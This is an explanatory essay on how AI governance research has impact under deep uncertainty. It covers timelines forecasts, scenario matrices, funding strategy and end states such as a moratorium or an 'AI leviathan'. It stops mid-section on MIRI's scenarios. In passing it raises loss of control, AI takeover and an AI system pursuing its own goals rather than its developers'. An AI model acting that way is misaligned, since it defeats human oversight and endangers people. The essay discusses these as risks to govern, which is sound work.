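# AI Governance Research Under Deep Uncertainty: How It Has Impact and How to Choose What to Work On

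## What AI governance researchers do, and what they cannot know in advance

AI governance is the set of norms, laws, institutions and decisions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the term also refers to the field that studies them. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) broadly described the field's concern as how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI, meaning systems far more capable and more dangerous than those of 2020.

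The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* sorts the work into three kinds. Some researchers try to understand the problem, asking when powerful systems might arrive, who will build them, and what could go wrong. Others map the options by finding out which actors (companies, chip makers, ministries, standards bodies) can influence AI, and how. The rest write proposals, such as a licensing regime for large models or a new international agency. At the time of the review, there was more organised work on understanding the problem than on drafting concrete proposals.

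Anyone who does or funds this work needs a theory of impact, an account of the steps by which a piece of work should improve outcomes. For example, a study of how smugglers move advanced chips into China could have these steps: the researcher finds a loophole, an official reads the study, the government closes the loophole, Chinese companies train weaker models, and American companies, under less competitive pressure, spend longer on safety tests. Any of these steps can fail. The official may ignore the study. If Chinese companies can copy an American model without many chips, closing the loophole won't weaken their models, however good the research was. In Dafoe's shorter account, research creates assets now that help someone make an important decision well later.

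### Known odds and deep uncertainty

Textbook methods for choosing under uncertainty assume that somebody knows the odds. A fire insurer is close to the ideal case. It has decades of claims to count, the causes of house fires change slowly, and nobody disputes that a burnt house is a loss. The insurer can list the possible states of the world (s₁, s₂ and so on), give each a probability p, put a value v on what an action a would bring about in each, and pick the action with the highest expected value:

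EV(a) = p₁ · v(a, s₁) + p₂ · v(a, s₂) + …

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in the RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, deal with problems where parts of this sum are missing. They use the term "deep uncertainty" when people do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of three things: how the main forces in the system interact, how likely the outcomes are, and how to value them. Without a model of the system, nobody can tell what an action would lead to in a given state. If the probabilities are unknown, the p's cannot be filled in, and people who disagree about values will fill in different v's.

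AI governance has all of these problems at once. Researchers have no agreed model of whether a pause in one country would make its rival slow down or speed up. They also have no track record from which to estimate the odds of the main events, because no one has built a superhuman general AI. People disagree about what a good result would be, even when they agree on the facts.

A person can always write down a probability, if only as a degree of belief, and Lempert and colleagues grant that a single decision-maker might come to trust such numbers. They worry more about groups. In climate policy, they expect each party to pick the odds that favour the policy it already wants, and they add that experts regularly underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. Their preferred remedy is robust decision making, which means looking for options that do acceptably well in many futures. The worry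 about biased odds also applies to AI, since many of the people who see its progress most closely work for companies that sell it. Still, this is a better reason to distrust anyone's odds than to stop using odds altogether.

### The main unknowns

Four of the big unknowns are technical. The most discussed is timelines, meaning when AI will reach a given level of capability. Another is how fast AI will progress after that, because AI systems that do AI research might compress years of work into months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead had to set a maximum for the time between automated coding and expert-level AI. His model left out the automation of chip research, so he gave equal weight to maximums of two, five and ten years, and to no maximum.

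Researchers also cannot know in advance how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, which affects how much governance the world needs. Dafoe points out that progress in managing competition between developers lowers the burden on safety research, and vice versa. If safety takes little extra work, a moderately careful company may manage it alone, but if it takes years, somebody has to hold back the companies that would skip it.

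The last technical unknown is which inputs governments can control. Chips look promising because they are physical objects and few firms make the best ones. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, called computing power the most important ingredient of AI in an interview for PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026). In the same interview, he described American companies' complaint that distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one, lets rivals follow quickly once a model is public. He also said that inspectors can count missiles far more easily than they can determine what an AI system can do.

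One geopolitical unknown is how large a role states will play. Governments drove the development of nuclear weapons and space flight, but so far companies have driven AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal compares about $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The US government could take a much larger part later, or its role could stay the same. The number of leading developers is also uncertain. Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, counts around five leading American companies. A proposal for industry self-restraint depends heavily on that number staying small, because five companies can plausibly reach a deal among themselves and fifty probably cannot.

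Even the current state of the AI contest between the United States and China is disputed. The AI Futures forecasters found Chinese models about four months behind on an index that combines many benchmarks, but doubted the figure because no Chinese system seemed to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Stanford University's AI Index measured a gap of only 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?* (2026). Whether the two governments will cooperate is even harder to predict. Sullivan recalled that it took nearly a year to get Beijing to agree that humans, never an AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and he considered that an easy case.

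### How three questions make eight worlds

Each of these unknowns multiplies the number of possible futures. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask whether AI will reach superintelligence (AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself) or level off for a long period with uneven abilities, whether rivals can copy a breakthrough quickly, and whether China is truly racing for the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman propose a different American policy for each.

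| World | AI progress | Copying | China | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a state-led crash programme; tighten chip controls as far as enforcement allows; talk to Beijing about loss of control |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Guard the lead, slow down where safety needs it, share access with allies |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively; harden cyber, biological and military defences |
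| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Hold back, or use a brief lead to build safeguards |
| 5 | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Fund long-term industrial policy; get AI into wide use early |
| 6 | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety, accountability and shared prosperity |
| 7 | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad, perhaps by open release |
| 8 | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default infrastructure |

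The value of export controls on chips varies across the worlds in the table. They are central in World 1. In World 3, their effect depends on why copying is easy. They are essentially useless if the reason is that China makes good chips of its own, but they still gain time if the reason is theft or distillation. In World 7 they may, in extreme cases, hurt America's efforts to spread its own systems. So the imagined study of chip smuggling could be among the most useful things a researcher writes, or close to worthless, regardless of its quality.

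The same goes for whole strategies. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the United States should build a technological lead over China and then use it to put safety first. That makes sense if copying is hard, but otherwise the lead may disappear before anyone can use it. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither side is likely to gain a decisive lead.

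Eight is also a low count. The seven unknowns in the last few paragraphs, with only two answers each, would give 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Many of those are implausible because the answers depend on one another. For example, Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence first. Yes-or-no answers also leave out a lot. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races between the two countries, including one to innovate and one to bring AI into the economy, and a country could easily lead in one and trail in another.

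The scheme has two gaps that matter for researchers. Sullivan and Feldman would add the question of whether superintelligence is beneficial or dangerous only once it appears to be within reach, which may be late for anyone whose work takes years to have an effect. They also measure success partly by whether America keeps its advantages over China, whereas Dafoe considers humanity as a whole. A researcher in Brussels or Beijing could therefore accept all eight worlds and still rank the policies differently.

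### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasters have at least published numbers for AI timelines. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave mid-2028 as his median date for an "Automated Coder", and Eli Lifland gave mid-2030. They define this as an AI that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using for software engineering. Three months earlier, their medians had been late 2029 and early 2032. They changed their forecasts partly because the length of coding tasks that AI can handle was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had assumed. By August, their dates had become slightly earlier again.

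In 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group, people who had published at leading AI conferences, and got very different results. Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the combined answers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047.

The two groups forecast different events. An Automated Coder replaces one occupation at one kind of company, while the survey asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That bar is higher even than another AI Futures milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The conditions differ too. Since August, the AI Futures forecasters have assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it. That assumption is awkward for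 governance researchers to use, because governance might cause such a slowdown. The differences in definitions and conditions, along with the survey's age, explain some of the gap between 2028 and 2047, though probably not all of it.

Some of the disagreement concerns the present. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* there is a simple model built on coding uplift, U, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. If U − 1 doubles every d months, then

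months until Automated Coder = d × log₂[(U at Automated Coder − 1) ÷ (U today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the finish. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the finish in May 2028, counting from August 2026. But estimates of today's uplift range from 1.04, the low end of a study by the evaluation group METR, to 4, the average in an April survey of Anthropic's own staff. Kokotajlo treats the first as roughly a lower bound and suspects the staff of overestimating. With the other guesses unchanged, the formula gives spring 2030 for an uplift of 1.04 and September 2027 for an uplift of 4. The date therefore varies by more than two and a half years depending on today's uplift, which people could in principle measure now.

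### Three pictures of advanced AI

Researchers also differ over what kind of thing advanced AI will be. Dafoe distinguishes three perspectives, and each leads to different work.

The superintelligence perspective centres on one or a few AI agents vastly more capable than humans, which might emerge after rapid self-improvement. The danger is that humans lose control to such an agent, and the chance to prevent this lies with whoever builds it. Someone who holds this view will study the culture and safety expertise of the few groups likely to build one first, and the race between them. Another question is how a developer should share control over a superintelligence and the wealth it creates, which Dafoe compares to writing a constitution.

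On the ecology perspective, many AI systems, rather than a single agent, together come to outperform humans at important tasks. Some of these systems are more like services or corporations than persons. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined a world in which machine minds displace humans from the economy without any one moment of takeover. Eric Drexler expects many narrow superhuman services, which he thinks would be easier to build safely. On this perspective, a researcher has to study how systems, companies and institutions affect one another, and knowing one laboratory well is of limited use.

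The third perspective, which most economists and policy analysts roughly share, treats AI as a general purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Even mundane AI could make surveillance cheap, reduce workers' share of income, or help a state find its enemy's nuclear submarines. Dafoe calls many of these risks structural and compares them to those of the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change without any one person or group being to blame. Because there is nobody whose behaviour can be corrected, there is no obvious last moment to step in. The useful researcher might be a specialist in nuclear deterrence or competition law who has learned enough about AI.

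All three pictures bear on the risk of human extinction. Dafoe argues that the second and third reveal risk factors, conditions that make a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it, and that work on these can matter more than work on the immediate cause, just as a campaign against smoking can do more about cancer than chemotherapy. The pictures are also compatible, since a superintelligence would emerge into a world that ordinary AI had already changed.

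Dafoe therefore wants the field to spread its people and money over many topics, though he admits that this makes setting priorities harder, since few subjects drop out. It also leaves individual researchers with a hard choice, because one person can learn perhaps one subject properly in a year, such as nuclear command systems or the safety rules of five companies. People disagree about how to choose that year's work. Some would build expertise that can adapt to whatever comes, while others would start from a safe end state and work backwards. Others would pick work that holds up in many futures, or focus on decisions that governments and companies will make soon.

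## Build diverse expertise that can adapt

Dafoe would want that year to produce an expert who is ready to work on problems that nobody has described yet. He is the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at the University of Oxford. His 2020 argument starts with a simple account of how research has an impact.

### Assets first, decisions later

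Dafoe calls this account the asset-decision model. At some point, someone will make a decision about AI that matters a great deal. That person might be a head of state, a general, a diplomat, a chief executive, an activist or an AI researcher. Earlier research helps if it produced assets that this person can use. Dafoe counts technical solutions and strategic insights as assets, but also a shared sense of what the risks are, a more cooperative outlook, competent advisers with good motives, and the credibility and connections that get those advisers a hearing.

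The researcher in the imagined chip-smuggling study sets out to find a loophole. In the process, she learns export law, meets the officials who enforce it, and earns a reputation for getting the facts right. If China starts making good chips of its own, the study loses most of its value, but she keeps her knowledge, contacts and reputation. Three years later, an official who has to design data centre inspections might well call her.

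The model suits deep uncertainty because nobody has to know in advance who will make the decision, when, or about what. This flexibility is also a weakness, because almost anything a researcher does could count as an asset for some decision. Anyone who uses the model honestly still has to say who might plausibly want the asset and how they would hear about it.

### Written answers and everything else

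Dafoe contrasts two views of which assets matter. On the product model, the value of research lies mainly in the written answers it produces. He thinks this fits applied research with a well-defined problem, such as the search for a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knew in advance how the final product would be useful. He also thinks researchers sustain the product model because they win grants by describing concretely what a project will deliver, and because their careers depend heavily on what they publish.

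Dafoe subscribes to the field-building model, in which most of the value of research comes from the people, skill, standing and networks it creates. A project can bring an expert from another discipline into AI governance or make an existing researcher more competent. It can give authority to people who think carefully about long-term risks. It can also widen the network so that the field can take in more junior people, train and test them, and place them in jobs.

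The two models can lead a funder to different choices. Suppose an experienced consultant would answer a question in six months, while a research group would take a year, put two newcomers on it, and write a slightly worse report. A funder who holds the product model would hire the consultant. On the field-building model, the group may be the better choice because two more people would then understand the subject.

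Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. He thinks the product accounts for more of the value in AI safety research, which is more technical, but still less than half.

The 80 per cent figure is a judgement with no data behind it. To check it, someone would have to trace important decisions back to particular papers, people and friendships and put a value on each, and most of those decisions haven't happened yet. The figure also comes from the founder of a centre that trains researchers, who has an interest in people believing it. It's hard to disprove in any single case, because an author whose paper nobody read can say that writing it improved her skills. The direction of the claim seems plausible for a young field with few experts, but the number shouldn't influence funding decisions.

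Researchers also cannot neglect their papers and keep the other 80 per cent. Dafoe points out that concentrating on good research products may still be the best way to build a field. Governments similarly award grants for basic science on the merits of the proposed research, but justify the spending by the trained people, networks and spin-off companies it produces. People become experts by trying to answer hard questions, and they earn credibility when others read their answers and find them sound.

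### Why blueprints fail and planning still pays

Dafoe's main example is the international control of AI, which he considers one of the most important problems in the field. A treaty would have to fit the strength of the governments involved, the risks they believe in, the parts of AI development that anyone can control, and relations between the great powers. He predicts that any attempt to write a blueprint many years ahead "is almost guaranteed to fail".

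To illustrate the prediction with invented numbers, suppose a blueprint depends on five features of the future, and its author has a 60 per cent chance of guessing each one correctly. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. A blueprint that is wrong in one or two places can still be useful, because people can revise it. But to revise it well, they need to understand why each part was there.

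Dafoe hopes to get that understanding from planning. He quotes Eisenhower's maxim that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". Someone who tries to draft a treaty runs into complications, such as what inspectors would need to see and why companies would refuse to show it, and remembers them when a different treaty is under discussion. Dafoe says he has learned a great deal about international control this way, through research, reading and conversation. He finds it hard to write the lessons down, but he can draw on them when a particular situation arises.

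He draws three requirements from the negotiations over nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946, which depended on personalities and diplomatic details that nobody could have foreseen decades earlier. The field needs experts on a wide range of global issues, these experts must be ready to adapt what they know to the deal under discussion, and people in power must trust them enough to include them in the negotiations. He makes an exception for urgent problems that have become clear, for which a written solution is more valuable.

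Other researchers can't check knowledge that stays in someone's head, and it is lost when that person retires or takes a job in another field. If a plan is written down, critics can find its mistakes before anyone acts on it, and others can still use it after its author leaves. So even if Dafoe is right that the first plan will fail, it seems worth writing down the reasons behind each part so that someone else can revise it.

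### A metropolis with a budget

Dafoe wants the field to become a "metropolis", a hub with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an "island", where people who worry about the long-term risks of AI mostly talk to one another. Under the ecology and general purpose technology perspectives, he expects existing institutions to strongly influence how AI turns out. If they do, people who don't think of themselves as AI researchers have much of the knowledge the field needs.

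The subjects also affect one another. Dafoe notes that competition policy for AI and the rivalry between great powers shape each other. A competition lawyer may want to break up a dominant AI company, while a security official may want to protect it as a national champion. If the two have never met, each is likely to give advice that the other could have shown to be unworkable.

The field can't fund everything, though. Dafoe says it must keep deliberating about its priorities, but he offers no rule for dividing the money.

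### Ten researchers and three futures

A small illustrative example shows what such a rule might look like. All of its numbers are invented. A field has ten researchers and faces three possible futures. In one, companies continue to lead AI development (probability 0.40). In another, governments take it over (0.35). In the last, AI levels off (0.25). Each researcher can prepare for only one of these futures, and the value of the field's work in any future is the square root of the number of researchers prepared for it. The expected value is therefore

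V = 0.40 · √n₁ + 0.35 · √n₂ + 0.25 · √n₃, where n₁ + n₂ + n₃ = 10

The square root represents diminishing returns. The first person to study a subject can correct the obvious mistakes, while the tenth mostly refines what the other nine have done. The first researcher adds 1 to the value, but the tenth adds only about 0.16.

Suppose all ten researchers start out preparing for the company-led future. If one switches to the future in which AI levels off, the field loses 0.40 × 0.16, or about 0.06, and gains 0.25 × 1, or 0.25. The field should keep moving researchers until one more would add the same amount in every future. With square-root returns, that happens when the number of researchers on each future is proportional to the square of its probability, which gives about 4.6, 3.6 and 1.8.

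| Split (company-led / state-led / levels off) | Value with diminishing returns | Value with linear returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 / 0 | 1.26 | 4.00 |
| 3.3 / 3.3 / 3.3 | 1.83 | 3.33 |
| 4.6 / 3.6 / 1.8 | 1.86 | 3.55 |

Even a risk-neutral funder should spread the researchers across topics, because the tenth person on a topic adds so little. The calculation uses the ordinary expected value from the previous section, and the square root describes how research turns into results, not how anyone feels about risk.

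Splitting the researchers also works well when the funder has the odds wrong. An equal split, which ignores the odds, loses less than 2 per cent of the best value. Suppose the funder has mixed up the most and least likely futures, so that the true probabilities are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. The split of 4.6, 3.6 and 1.8 would still yield 1.74, but putting all ten researchers into the future the funder thinks most likely would yield only 0.79. Splitting is therefore useful where people can't agree on the odds.

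The case for spreading researchers across futures depends on diminishing returns. If every researcher added as much as the one before, the field should put all ten into the most likely future, as the last column of the table shows. A minimum team size also weakens the case. If a team of fewer than four achieved nothing, the field would do best to abandon the least likely future and divide its people roughly 5.7 to 4.3 between the other two, for a value of 1.68. If the minimum were six, ten researchers could form only one useful team.

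Which of these best fits AI governance probably depends on the topic. One specialist in nuclear command systems can give a minister useful advice, but designing a way to verify a treaty may take lawyers, engineers and former inspectors years of working together. A sensible portfolio could therefore have one or two people on each of many subjects, and large teams on a few.

The example has so far left out the adaptability that Dafoe cares about. Suppose instead that each of the ten people is useful in all three futures, but only a fraction g as useful as the right specialist. The value is then √(10g) whichever future arrives, which beats the best split of specialists if g is above 0.345, a little more than a third. With eight equally likely futures, g would only have to be above an eighth. But somebody who knows a little about everything may be of no use when an official asks a hard question,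 in which case g is close to zero. Dafoe therefore wants people who have deep knowledge of something and can apply it to a new problem.

### A funder short of people and goals

Luke Muehlhauser gave similar advice as a funder. He led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has supported work on AI safety since 2015. In the organisation's 2020 post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, he explained that it was hard to find intermediate goals, meaning specific aims such as a law or a safety practice, that would clearly make a good final outcome more likely. For example, stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might favour development in countries with lower safety standards.

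The funder therefore supported research into which goals were worth pursuing, work on the few goals that already looked good, advice to governments and companies, and efforts to build the field. Muehlhauser wanted those efforts to create institutions, professional networks and ways for people to show that they were qualified, as well as to train individuals.

In 2021 he described three bottlenecks. The first was a shortage of people. He was looking for longtermists, who give great weight to how their actions affect the far future, and guessed that there were only a few thousand. Far fewer had the skills for AI governance. The second was a lack of strategic clarity. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced colleagues, he found very little agreement on which goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk. Third, he found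 it hard to define research projects that would settle such questions when done by people who didn't share his long-term perspective.

These problems made one another worse. Muehlhauser lacked clear goals, so he needed people who would use their own judgement about what helped in the long run, and there were few of them. Clear goals would have let him pay anyone who was good at pursuing them, whatever they thought about the far future. He couldn't easily hire outsiders to find the goals either, because he didn't know how to write the assignment.

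One reader, who had helped governments with long-term planning, objected that hardly anyone had tried the standard methods for this kind of problem, such as mapping out near-term scenarios and testing a range of options against them. He had found it fairly easy to come up with sensible goals, such as making sure that the people with influence over AI would be well equipped to make decisions when the time came. Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work in private, but that it usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions. Even the goal of better-informed governments lacked general support, partly because some colleagues doubted it would make much difference. The reader still had a point, because outsiders can't learn from unpublished work.

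Muehlhauser advised preparing for a possible "crunch time", a period of one to twenty years in which people might make the decisions that most affect how advanced AI turns out. He guessed that if it came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last between two and fifteen years. He expected technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places to make many of these decisions, along with technology companies that have very large amounts of compute (processing power) and perhaps a few chip companies. Before then, a person could build skill and a reputation in or near such organisations and learn what constrains the people who work there.

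He was more cautious about research into strategy itself. Several people, including him, had tried for years to work out which goals were worth pursuing, without gaining much clarity. He recommended that newcomers first study many subjects, talk to experienced people, and work in a government or a leading AI company, ideally both. Otherwise, they could take on a narrow question already chosen by someone with that background.

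A serious drawback of this advice is that it takes years to follow, and nobody will announce the start of the crunch. Someone who begins a ten-year climb through a ministry may reach a senior position only after the important decisions have been made. People who spend a decade earning an institution's trust may also come to share its blind spots. But unlike a detailed treaty draft, the skills keep some of their value if the crunch comes late or never.

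### What one person should do

A portfolio is spread across a whole field. One person who copied it by spending 46 per cent of the year on one future, 36 on another and 18 on the last would probably not become an expert in any of them, because expertise takes a minimum amount of study. A few weeks of export law, for example, won't qualify anyone to advise on it.

The invented example shows why specialists can serve the field as a whole. Suppose the ten researchers have settled into groups of five, three and two. An eleventh would add about 0.085 to the expected value by preparing for the company-led future, 0.094 for the state-led one, and 0.079 for the one in which AI levels off. These differences are small, but if she is 50% better than her colleagues at the work for a world in which AI levels off, she would add about 0.114 there, more than an average newcomer could add anywhere. Once a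 field is reasonably balanced, personal fit should weigh more than the odds of each future.

Muehlhauser gave similar advice. Because there was so little agreement on strategy, he thought people should choose projects and careers largely for what they would learn about themselves and the skills they would build. But individual choices like these don't spread people evenly across a field. If everyone believes they have a gift for whatever is fashionable that year, they will crowd into one subject and neglect others. Funders and research directors can see more of the whole field, so funding the neglected subjects is mainly their responsibility.

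Dafoe's own career is an example of specialising within a diverse field. He left GovAI for the AI company DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, after informally advising two of its leaders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, he said he could be more useful inside the company, where he understood the decisions better and could reach more of the people who made them. He thinks that a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the people making decisions at pivotal moments in history. He therefore wants to support leaders who are competent and careful about safety, as well as advise them, and he sees Hassabis and Legg that way. His praise isn't strong evidence, since he works for them, and his move will matter much less if another company or a government takes the lead. But GovAI carried on without him, so the field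 didn't have to bet on DeepMind too.

### How the practice has changed

GovAI has kept training people while paying more attention to current decisions. It writes in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it began from the speculative premise that AI would transform the world, and that the key question is now what decision-makers can do about it. In 2025 it hosted its largest group of year-long visitors so far, and alumni of its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. It plans to expand its presence in Washington, support careers outside research and policy, and broaden its expertise through new lines of research.

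Muehlhauser changed his mind about goals sooner. In April 2023, he wrote that much had changed in two years and published twelve policy ideas for the United States. They included licences for developing the most advanced models, tracking of the best chips, independent safety tests, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. He warned that nobody had examined any of the ideas enough, and that any of them could still do more harm than good. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip manufacturing and AI research, but by 2023 he weakly expected them to do harm, and he thought further analysis could change his mind again.

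In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he later identified a different obstacle, calling a lack of political will the greatest barrier to action that would really reduce the risk. He also credited most of the concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes, which is roughly the kind of career he had recommended.

His employer still funds people who disagree with each other. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen explain that early uncertainty led the funder to support academic research, new institutions and training. They consider disagreement among its grantees an advantage. For example, it has funded one group whose researchers found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop pathogens, and another, at RAND, that found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack. Its funding has become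 more specific, however. Alongside training and institutions, it now pays for ways to find out what AI systems can do, and for technical and legal safeguards.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). One of its teams now plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while others, each with its own topic, hedge across different timelines. Like the ten researchers, it spreads its work across possible futures, but it also makes some very large single bets, including $160 million for one new organisation that works on technical alignment.

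The contrast between products and people has also become less sharp. In Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney, who now leads its work on American AI policy, says he wants both well-vetted ideas "on the shelf" and thoughtful people "in the room". Much of the shortage of goals has eased, but people are still scarce. Coefficient Giving now sees more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its main limit is its own staff's time.

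## Choose a safe end state and work back from it

Muehlhauser couldn't tell which goals would make a good outcome more likely. One way to look for such goals is to describe the good outcome, ask what would have to happen just before it, and continue backwards until you reach something a researcher could do this year. The research group Convergence Analysis argued for this approach in a 2024 essay. It borrowed the term "theory of victory" from warfare to mean a safe end state together with a plausible strategy for reaching it.

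### What would count as victory

Convergence Analysis wants the end state to be safe for a very long time, because even a small yearly risk of extinction eventually becomes a near certainty. At 1 per cent a year, humanity's chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving a thousand years is practically zero. The group suggests an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. But an expected 300 years, at the lower end of that range, still means a yearly risk of one in 300, which adds up to a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century.

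The end state should also leave people free to change course later, since a permanent dictatorship might be safe from AI and still be terrible. The strategy has to be plausible, so it can't rely on every company agreeing to stop at once. It has to give people something to do, which rules out hoping for a lucky technical barrier. The theory should hold up whether AI arrives soon or late and whether safety turns out to be easy or hard. The group expects this will usually take a set of conditional plans, with different end states for different circumstances.

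Much AI governance work instead starts from a list of dangers, such as loss of control or misuse by terrorists, and tries to prevent each one. Convergence Analysis objects that a measure against one danger can make another worse. For example, moving all advanced AI into one well-guarded government project would make models harder to steal but also make it easier for whoever runs the project to seize power. People who never say what end state they want may also work against each other without noticing.

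The group adds that aiming for one thing is easier than avoiding many. It compares this to chess, where beginners often do better by learning one opening arrangement, such as the London system, than by memorising every trap. But players like the London system because they can set it up against almost any reply, so it is a better example of a move that works in many situations than of working back from checkmate.

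The history of nuclear weapons is a harder case. In the 1940s, Albert Einstein called for a world government, and Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm. Neither happened. Deterrence fails the group's own test, because it works only if leaders act rationally, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Limits on the spread of weapons and cuts in arsenals also reduced the danger without bringing about either man's end state. A defender of theories of victory could answer that the world is still exposed to nuclear war because it never reached a safe end state.

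### Three end states for AI

Convergence Analysis discusses three possible end states without choosing between them. One is a moratorium, in which countries indefinitely stop AI development beyond some threshold. Humanity could keep using weaker systems and lift the ban once it had good safeguards. But every country able to build advanced AI would have to comply, and each would have a strong reason to cheat.

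Another end state is an "AI leviathan", meaning a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. This would solve the enforcement problem, but a mistake in the leviathan's design could be permanent. Aiming for this end state also makes little sense if the first such system would probably pursue its own goals.

The last is defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Governments and companies would speed up the development of technologies such as cybersecurity and protection against pathogens, so that defence stays ahead of attack. But companies have little commercial reason to put defence first, and people often can't tell in advance whether a technology will mainly help attackers or defenders. The group suspects that defensive acceleration would work better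 alongside a moratorium than alone.

### How the best strategy changes with the facts

These end states are a long way off. The choice among three nearer-term strategies depends heavily on two of the unknowns, timelines and the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to reliably have the goals their developers intend).

Under cooperative development, governments regulate many developers and help the careful ones build defences before dangerous capabilities spread. Under strategic advantage, the United States, perhaps with allies, takes control of its leading AI projects and races to build aligned AI first. Under a global moratorium, countries jointly slow or stop the most advanced AI development. The table gives a rough judgement of which strategy suits which circumstances, for someone with no other reason to prefer one.

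| Time until transformative AI | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 years or less | Moratorium may be needed | Moratorium | Moratorium |
| Up to 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with strong oversight, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
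| More than 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

Winning a race is only worthwhile if the winner can control what it builds. If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins, so a moratorium looks best in the right-hand column. Given decades, though, scientists might solve even a very hard problem, and cooperative development then looks best because it has the fewest dangers of its own. It doesn't put all power in one place or give up the benefits of AI. In the top row, there is too little time for regulators to learn or for defences to spread.

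The forecasts in the first section fall at opposite ends of this table. The top two rows matter most if transformative AI follows soon after the Automated Coder that Kokotajlo forecasts for 2028, and the bottom row matters most if the survey's forecast of 2047 is right.

Someone who doesn't know which row applies should also consider how easy it would be to switch. Cooperative development can turn into a race or a moratorium, but a race is hard to leave once rivals have joined it. A moratorium could give way to cooperative development, but AI might then advance very suddenly if chips had kept improving in the meantime. This favours cooperative development as a starting point, unless timelines are so short that nobody would have time to switch.

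*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, written by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, makes finer distinctions. It describes nine visions of how the world could get through the arrival of powerful AI without an AI takeover, a war or a seizure of power by a small group. The visions differ in how far governments get involved, how centralised development becomes and how the great powers relate to each other.

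Delaney and colleagues are mainly interested in how beliefs lead to policies. A person's view on a question such as the pace of AI progress affects which vision she prefers, and that vision affects which policies she supports. They find that almost all of the visions favour better cybersecurity at AI companies. A larger American lead over China is less valuable in visions that try to preserve a balance of power.

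### Four scenarios and about 400 questions

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) turn four scenarios into a list of research questions. For each scenario, they ask what would make it viable, what the main difficulties are and what a successful end would look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that moved from technical safety research towards policy in 2023.

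In the scenario they favour, the world builds the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI everywhere (an "Off Switch"), then uses it for a halt that may last decades. In the second, the US government races to develop AI and establish control over it worldwide. In the third, today's light regulation continues, and in the fourth, rival powers slow each other down by threatening sabotage.

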